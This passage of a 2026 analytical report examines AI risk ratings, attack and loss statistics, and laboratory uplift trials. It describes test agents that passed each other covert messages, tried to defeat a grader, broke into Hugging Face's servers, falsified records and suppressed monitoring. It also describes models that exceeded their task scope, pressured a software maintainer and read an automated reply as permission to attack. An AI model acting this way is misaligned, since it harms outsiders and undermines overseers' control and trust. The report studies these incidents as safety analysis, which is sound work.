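No attacker in these accounts is reported to have used a model rated Critical. The espionage campaign used Claude, which had no comparable rating because Anthropic's framework had no formal cyber threshold. The ARTEX attackers mostly used DeepSeek's models, which OpenAI's scale doesn't cover. An organisation that watched only for misuse of models rated High or Critical would have missed most of what the FBI described.

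Still, 170 of the 289 reports in *AI Hacking Incidents* don't name a model, so attackers may have used highly rated models more often than the public record shows. The named models are also a skewed sample, because Anthropic can see and report misuse of Claude on its own service, but nobody can monitor a model that a gang has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

The FBI's explanation for DeepSeek's popularity is some evidence that safeguards work. If attackers choose a model partly because it doesn't refuse their requests, the refusals and account bans on other models are deterring at least some of them. Safeguards on a model rated high-risk may therefore have reduced the harm from that model by more than they reduced total harm, because attackers switched to other models.

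Attackers can also use the leading models through other people's accounts. Criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the AI access, sometimes to models whose safeguards have been defeated. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) gives prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the small chunks of text AI companies bill by. Banning an account is less effective when the attacker can buy access to another so cheaply.

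### Whether losses rose

The evidence that AI has made attacks faster and more numerous is much stronger than the evidence that it has increased losses. The best official loss figure comes from the FBI, which recorded $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025, according to Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026). That is about 5% of the $17.7 billion in total losses reported in ThreatCluster's *Cyber Fraud Costs U.S. Victims Over $17 Billion in 2025, FBI Reports*. AI-related losses for the whole year were below the $1 billion figure that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses for damage from a single incident.

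Most of the $893 million has little to do with hacking. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Criminals use AI in these scams to create fake people and voices, whereas a cyber rating concerns breaking into computers. So the best official figure for losses from AI mostly measures harm closer to persuasion, which OpenAI no longer rates.

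The FBI thinks the figure may be too low, since victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. The category was also new in 2025, so the figure can't be compared with earlier years, and the year ended before OpenAI gave any model a High cyber rating. The FBI's total for 2026 will be more useful, though better reporting of AI use could raise it even if the number of AI-assisted crimes didn't change.

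Evidence of losses caused directly by hacking is clearer in India. The country's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, reported that AI-assisted attackers had changed business records so that banks' and payment firms' own systems made unauthorised payments. In an earlier campaign, AI agents cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In gave no total for the losses, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). India's cybercrime centre described payments of several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000).

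Interpol reported that total losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and it linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrimes there. Multiplying the losses by 55% would not give the harm caused by AI, because a theft would count towards the 55% even if the criminal only used a chatbot to translate one email and might have succeeded without it.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that the average cost of recovering from an attack rose 11% to $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, but the median ransom payment fell. Software flaws had been the most common way in for three years but no longer were. Malicious email accounted for 26% of attacks. If AI's ability to exploit flaws were already driving ransomware attacks, the share that began with a flaw should probably have risen.

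IBM found that AI-driven breaches cost companies an average of $6.04 million, about $1 million more than other malicious attacks. Criminals may be more likely to use AI against large companies, where any breach costs more, so AI itself may not account for all of the difference.

### The claim about 84% of ransomware attacks

The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack.

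Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) explains that the 84% combines two different answers. Attackers used AI in 40% of cases and exploited the victim's own AI systems in 44%. An attacker who steals files through a company's internal chatbot may have used no AI of their own, so the 40% is the relevant figure for whether AI makes criminals more capable.

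The two figures can be added only if no case involved both. If attackers who used AI were as likely as others to exploit the victim's AI, about 18% of cases would involve both, and the combined share would be 66%. If the overlap were as large as possible, the combined share would be 44%. The survey may have allowed only one answer, which would make the addition valid but hide cases where both happened.

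The French results cast more doubt on the 40% figure. In France, only 1% of attacks involved AI on the attackers' side, while 20% exploited the victim's systems. Ransomware gangs work across borders, so they are unlikely to use AI in a large share of attacks elsewhere but almost never in France. French respondents may have understood the question differently, or been less willing to guess.

Many respondents probably had to guess, because ransomware victims see locked files and a demand for money, not the software the attackers used to plan the attack. In a separate survey by the security firm Proofpoint, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 65% of victims said AI made the attack more effective. That is even harder to judge, because victims would have to know how well the attack would have gone without AI.

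Forty per cent of 1,200 respondents is 480 organisations, more than the 289 reports of AI-assisted attacks of every kind that *AI Hacking Incidents* has collected since 2023. One report can cover many victims, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other, but either most such attacks never get a published report or many victims are wrong in thinking AI was used, and probably both.

Even if the 84% were accurate, it wouldn't mean AI caused those attacks. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director who sits on Semperis's board, told CBS News that when attackers exploit a company's AI, what lets them in is "probably the same weakness that existed before".

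### Early warning or coincidence

The best argument for treating the ratings as an early warning rests on timing and scale. OpenAI gave its first High cyber rating in February 2026, and a model can reach that level by removing the bottlenecks to attacking at scale. By the autumn, one hacker was attacking 1,200 websites with a few lines of instructions. The attackers mostly used cheaper models from other companies, but the rating could still be a useful warning. If abilities appear first in the most expensive models and spread to cheap ones within months, a High rating for one company's model is a reason to prepare for attacks that use another company's.

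The cyber ratings match the recorded attacks imperfectly. Many of the targets were poorly maintained, so models below the High threshold may have been enough to attack them. The espionage campaign also began five months before the first High rating, so the rating seems to have come late as a warning of AI-run attacks.

The case against crediting the ratings is that almost everything to do with AI has risen since 2023. The yearly number of attack reports has a correlation of 0.96 with the calendar year, so any series that rose steadily over the same period, such as AI companies' revenue or the number of chatbot users, would probably match the reports about as well as the ratings do.

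Reports also did not grow faster, in relative terms, after the first High rating. They tripled from 2024 to 2025, when no OpenAI model had that rating. If reports continue at the rate seen up to mid-November, 2026 will end with about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. Growth may have slowed only because the earlier numbers were so small, but these figures are not evidence that the rating marked a turning point.

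A fairer test would be whether attacks made easier by highly rated abilities have grown faster than other attacks. If models that can find zero-days are changing crime, attacks using zero-days should increase relative to those using stolen passwords. The jump in August hints at this, but one month of data is not enough to tell. It is also too early to judge the Critical ratings, because the latest of these reports came less than three months after Astra's release, and Astra's safeguards are supposed to prevent the attacks that would confirm its rating.

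So far, the ratings have predicted the direction of change reasonably well, but they have poorly predicted which models criminals would use and how they would break into systems. There isn't enough evidence to say that the ratings predicted losses.

### Finding flaws before criminals do

More capable models can also reduce harm. CNA reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped the researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core, or kernel, of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with suggested fixes.

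The ability to find and exploit unknown flaws counts towards a Critical rating, and it also makes GPT-6 Cyber useful to defenders. This dual use makes counts of disclosed flaws harder to interpret. Google found that the number of publicly disclosed flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026, but some of that increase may come from defenders finding flaws that had been there for years.

The benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes, because publishing a fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Systems like exploit_agent take advantage of the delay between a fix's release and its installation. After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers became public, an attacker who was probably using a language model targeted hundreds of organisations within four days, according to IT-Administrator.

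Suppose a model finds 100 unknown flaws in a program. Without the model, criminals would have found and exploited 10 of them, and every user would have been vulnerable. Now the maintainers fix all 100, but 30% of users install the fixes too late, and criminals use the fixes to build attacks on 20 of the flaws. Those users are vulnerable to 20 flaws instead of 10, while everyone else is vulnerable to none. The average drops from 10 flaws per user to 6, so the total harm probably falls even though the slowest users are worse off. If better AI tools let criminals attack 50 of the flaws, the average rises to 15, and the search for flaws has done more harm than good.

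## Harm caused by the companies' own models under test

Google and the FBI described people using AI as a tool for attacks, and the formula for added harm likewise starts with the number of attacks that people attempt. The formula leaves out harm from a model that attacks someone without being asked to. This can happen during testing, when companies often switch off a model's safeguards to see how much it can do. In July 2026, such an attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

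### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models write attacks for known software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from ordinary users. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet.

Two models took part in the breach, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

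On July 8, agents running on these models began reaching the public internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They copied login details, four private code repositories and some private data. They also changed one of the company's private repositories, but the change never reached its products. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had collected some of the same login details that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in, so the two companies' findings support each other.

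OpenAI let outside researchers study why the agents did this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw in question couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

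Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for information about how it worked. METR thinks this was the main motive for the attack. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never built that check into the scorer, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

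Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents attacked to get the answers to the test, but this now looks less likely to be the main reason. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. However, METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so it wasn't an innocent misunderstanding.

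METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted there.

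The break-in caused far less damage than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, but it was serious. It affected a real company and happened during the kind of test OpenAI uses to decide its cyber ratings.

### What the cyber rating had said

No OpenAI model was rated Critical in July, and OpenAI says that Astra, the first to get that rating, was not involved in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably rated High, because OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since its first High-rated model in February. The research model apparently had no public rating, because OpenAI publishes ratings when it releases a model.

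A High rating would have been a fair warning of the agents' ability, since the threshold covers automating whole operations, which is close to what they did. But the rating doesn't cover whether a model will attack someone without instructions, or whether the company's sandbox can contain it. OpenAI's framework also required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, not High.

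Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says its safeguards for ordinary users would have prevented the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI had switched them off during the original test to get an accurate score, so they offered no protection.

OpenAI had more specific warnings than the rating. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another, and some had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, the day before agents reached the internet again.

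Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier. The signs were better evidence of an approaching breach than any ExploitGym score because they came from agents breaking the rules in the same research environment.

### Similar incidents

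Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Siddik notes that a misconfiguration had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet, although the prompt described it as an offline simulation. The models therefore had some reason to treat real organisations as part of the exercise.

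In late September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had accessed public and non-public files.

AISI discovered an incident of its own on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

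Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs weren't independent, because most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Mythos 5 therefore wouldn't necessarily go out of bounds in a fifth of all hacking exercises.

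The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. AISI agrees that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. Some of the prompts also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it.

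### Ability, disposition and containment

A model under test can harm outsiders only if it is able to attack them, does so without being asked, and can reach them. Disposition is how inclined the model is to act beyond its instructions, and containment is the set of barriers and permissions that determine what it can reach.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests of a model that tries to break out of its sandbox in 1% of them and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, which gives 100 attempts and 5 breaches. A newer model is much better at hacking and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, but it tries in only 0.1% of tests, which gives 10 attempts and 2 breaches. The newer model gets a higher cyber score but causes fewer breaches. If the company fixes the weaknesses in its sandbox, either model might cause no breaches, and its score would stay the same.

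Each of these properties needs a different kind of test. Testers measure ability by telling a model to attack and helping it do its best. They measure disposition by giving the model a chance to break the rules and seeing whether it does, preferably without the model detecting that it is being watched. They can test containment by having experts or other models attack the sandbox, without learning anything about the tested model's disposition. Siddik points out that a benchmark score contains no information about the model's containment.

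Containment also depends on what access testers choose to allow. The danger in AISI's case came from the internet access it had granted its agents, a decision it says it didn't revisit quickly enough as models improved. The agents never broke out of their sandbox, so a test of whether the sandbox was secure could have found nothing wrong.

Disposition is hard to measure partly because even rare behaviour matters when a company runs so many agents. If one agent in 1,000 would attack an outsider, a test with 100 runs would miss the problem about 90% of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and at that rate 20,000 agents would produce about 20 attacks. The agents also shared what they found, so a single success could help hundreds of others. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, so testing agents one at a time can underestimate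 the danger.

Training can also change how a model tends to behave. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent, and during part of that training, agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another's notes. The training may have rewarded the behaviour that later led to the breach, though that would be hard to prove. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to look for such causes and examine whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

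### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

After the breach, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack honeypots (decoy targets) instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Neither model had its usual cyber safeguards.

AISI got the opposite result in a simulation, also run without cyber classifiers. It measured how often models carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of their task. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reported.

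Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a third comparison, from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI counted the times a model seriously exceeded what the user had authorised in simulated tasks, such as by using a login it had found to read private messages.

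| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots: tried to attack a decoy | 56% of tests | None |
| OpenAI's simulated tasks: serious flags | 73 | 34 in 54,218 tasks |
| AISI's simulation: completed an attack outside its scope | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

Differences in the models' abilities may explain part of the disagreement. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so a more skilled model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to attack. If both models tried to attack in 30% of runs, Astra would have had to complete nearly all of its attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol about a fifth. But AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

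The tests also put the models in different situations. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before Astra proposed an attack. The summary may have made breaking the rules look like the only option left. OpenAI based its honeypots on a breach that it was already training its models not to repeat. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting.

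A simulation can show that a model will sometimes attack outsiders under given conditions, without putting real outsiders at risk. Researchers can also use it to compare models fairly if the conditions are the same for each. But it can't show how often a model would attack outsiders in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and tasks are usually possible. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. It might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because someone is probably watching. AISI therefore concludes only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

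### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's cyber threat model for Astra describes how Astra could lead to severe harm. It now covers unauthorised actions by Astra as well as misuse by people, and the company applies it to both development and release. After the breach, OpenAI shut down the research model, blocked ExploitGym from running, and tightened the isolation and network controls around its training systems. It kept the largest of its paused training runs on hold until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. It also trained Astra to respect restrictions and added monitoring of the model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

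The definition of Critical, however, is still about ability. OpenAI considers disposition and containment when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders have to look for evidence about both elsewhere in the system card.

The monitoring has known weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning when told to. According to a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

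### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed that lawsuit on November 16, accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. His office said the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" both because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and because it tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

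Bonta described the breach as one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total only $400,000 if the court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

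OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support his point that the problem is common. They don't refute the charge of carelessness, because OpenAI had found its agents in control of an internal service three days before they reached the internet again.

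## What laboratory trials and the record of attacks say about biology ratings

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed little more than a network connection. Yet companies rate biological risk largely from written questions, which models now answer better than most experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That figure comes from a METR (2026) article by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial of AI help so far.

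Scores like that have become common, even among models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

### From a good answer to a working experiment

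Answering a written question about a failed experiment is only part of troubleshooting, because whoever wrote the question has already noticed the failure, picked out the details that matter and described them in technical language. A novice in the lab has to do all of this alone, and may not realise for days that anything is wrong. The novice may also not recognise bad advice from a model.

Companies use written questions even to test tacit knowledge, or practical skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists SecureBio's virology test under the heading "Knowledge (Formal and Tacit)". But a written test can cover only what someone has put into words. A model may describe healthy cells correctly, but a beginner looking through a microscope may still not know whether their own cells are healthy.

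Physical work also takes time and supplies. A model can correct a wrong answer in seconds, but a novice who contaminates a dish of cells may lose a week's work. If the novice can't tell which step went wrong, the next attempt may fail in the same way.

Suppose an experiment has ten steps, and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The novice then has about an 11% chance of completing the experiment. If a model makes the novice perfect at the two steps that depend on written knowledge but doesn't help with the other eight, that chance rises only to 17%, an uplift by a factor of about 1.6. The model could still score 100% on a test about those two steps.

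### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally screen dangerous requests.

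Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

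The trial comes close to a direct test of OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021. The internet without AI is a fair stand-in for those tools. The timing also fits, because OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on July 17, 2025, three weeks into the trial.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

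AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

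The participants' records suggest why this early progress didn't lead to more finished work. People with AI placed their first orders sooner, but the orders were no more accurate, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Forty per cent of people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models most were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text.

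During the trial, people who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

### Experts expected more

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone had seen them. The median prediction was that 12% of the trial's participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists expected 30% and 40%, which made them the least accurate group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%.

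The virologists overestimated how well novices would do without AI by a factor of more than four. Companies also rely on expert judgement to turn scores into ratings. Seventeen people is a small sample, but the result is a reason to be careful with any threshold based on what specialists think a beginner could do.

The experts were too optimistic about some tasks, but not about growing human cells. More than half of the people without AI learned to do this with no teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because beginners usually learn it from a mentor. A lack of tacit knowledge may therefore hold novices back less in some tasks than OpenAI's hypothesis about laboratory skill implies. In the DNA task, wrong information from the models seems to have been a large part of the problem.

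### Neither proof of uplift nor proof of safety

The trial had only nine successes in total, so luck could have changed its main result. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

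Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. I estimate that a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate itself.

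The researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that it helps at all. This is the trial's best single estimate of laboratory uplift, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. It also uses results from easier tasks, such as growing cells, to estimate the effect on harder ones that few people completed.

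Whether these numbers are reassuring depends on how much uplift would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety researcher. The trial is good evidence against an average effect that large from mid-2025 models, since 5 is well outside both intervals, but it can't rule out a doubling.

The trial differed from a real plot in ways that could make AI look either more or less useful. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so a real plot would be harder. But a plotter could work for more than eight weeks, get help from other people and practise using the models. With more time, the group with AI might turn its early lead into more completed work, or the group without it might catch up.

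The trial also had too few successes to find out whether a handful of people gained far more than the average.

### What newer models might change

GPT-5 became available to participants in August 2025, when the trial had about two weeks left. Companies have since released several generations of stronger models, and some of the weaknesses that held participants back may be gone. Of the 13 open models the Beam report compared, 11 solved all ten tasks in a DNA design test at least once in three tries. The test ran entirely on computers, so it can't show that the designs would work in a laboratory, but it covers the kind of work where the models of 2025 often misled people.

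Newer models can also improve real experiments. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard laboratory method more efficient. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism. This is evidence that a model can help people who already know how to run a laboratory, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could have used the same advice.

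People may also get better at using the models. The METR article notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and that other companies can take months to build useful tools around a new model. A trial run shortly after a model's release can therefore underestimate the help it will eventually give. However, a better model can't improve a person's manual dexterity, and it won't necessarily help someone who doesn't think to send it a photograph.

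Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed lowered their predictions for future trials after learning the results. They expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have tended to improve faster than forecasters expect, so these predictions may be too low.

Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with novices since the 2025 trial, and earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The METR article proposes a large trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which an AI company can afford, but four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Companies released four leading models while the trial itself was running.

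### Uplift on paper and on screen

Trials that ask people to answer questions or write plans have found much larger effects. Researchers from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices with AI got about 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

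The study describes this as making novices "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original.

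The difference between odds and rates matters more when the tasks are easier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, according to CSIS. If 10% succeeded without a model, 34% would succeed with one. If 50% succeeded without a model, 82% would succeed with one, an uplift of about 1.6.

On the virology test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' average of 22.2%. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model scored 49%, and novices with AI scored 25%.

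When the task is to submit a correct answer, a novice can gain a lot by copying one from a model. In a laboratory, the novice also has to use the answer to carry out an experiment. This is probably the main reason the two kinds of trial had different results, since both used mid-2025 models and compared them with using the internet without AI.

One of the eight task sets suggests another reason. Both groups received the scientific paper they needed for a long virology exercise, and the AI group did no better (53% compared with 58%). Zhang and colleagues think the models lost their advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, uplift will be higher in a trial where participants have to find the information themselves.

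The sample was also small, despite the many tests. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and another 47 people did the programming tasks.

Written trials have already affected companies' decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, partly because novices using AI had done notably better in the company's trials on acquiring biological weapons. They add that earlier company trials had as few as eight to ten participants. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models available in Active Site's laboratory trial. The two results are compatible because a model can improve a plan without helping anyone carry it out.

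### One score of 56

The average scores in Reflection AI's trial can easily mislead. Twenty people with no science degree had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. An expert marked each plan on 14 points, and the mean score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3.

Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and the small sample but concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

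The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. If people with only a search engine would all have scored zero, even a low average could be a real gain. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a rise from no ability to some ability as a warning in itself. The person who scored 56 may also matter more than the other nine, because an attack needs only one capable plotter. With one high score among ten people, the true share who would score that high could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

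A high mark wouldn't mean that the plan works. The experts left several important points out of the marking scheme so that it couldn't serve as a guide to making the virus.

| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Comparison | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% with internet only | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% with internet only | 1.25 |
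| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers to computer-based tasks | About 17% | About 5% with internet only | About 3.5 |
| AI Security Institute | Wrote a feasible protocol | Not given by CSIS | Internet only | 4.7 times the odds |
| Reflection AI | Mean mark for a written plan | 0.4 (Beam) | 6.6 (Kimi K3) | Can't be calculated |

The uplift is smaller when the outcome measured is closer to finished laboratory work. The trials also differ in their participants, time limits and difficulty, so the outcome may not explain all of the difference. But the first two rows come from the same people using the same models, and the apparent effect still ranges from slightly harmful to moderately helpful.

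### What a lack of attacks would show

Even if nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with a model's help, that is surprisingly weak evidence that the risk is low, though some people would consider experience a better guide than any trial.

If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3*r*), or about 5% when *r* is one. Three years without an attack therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one a year.

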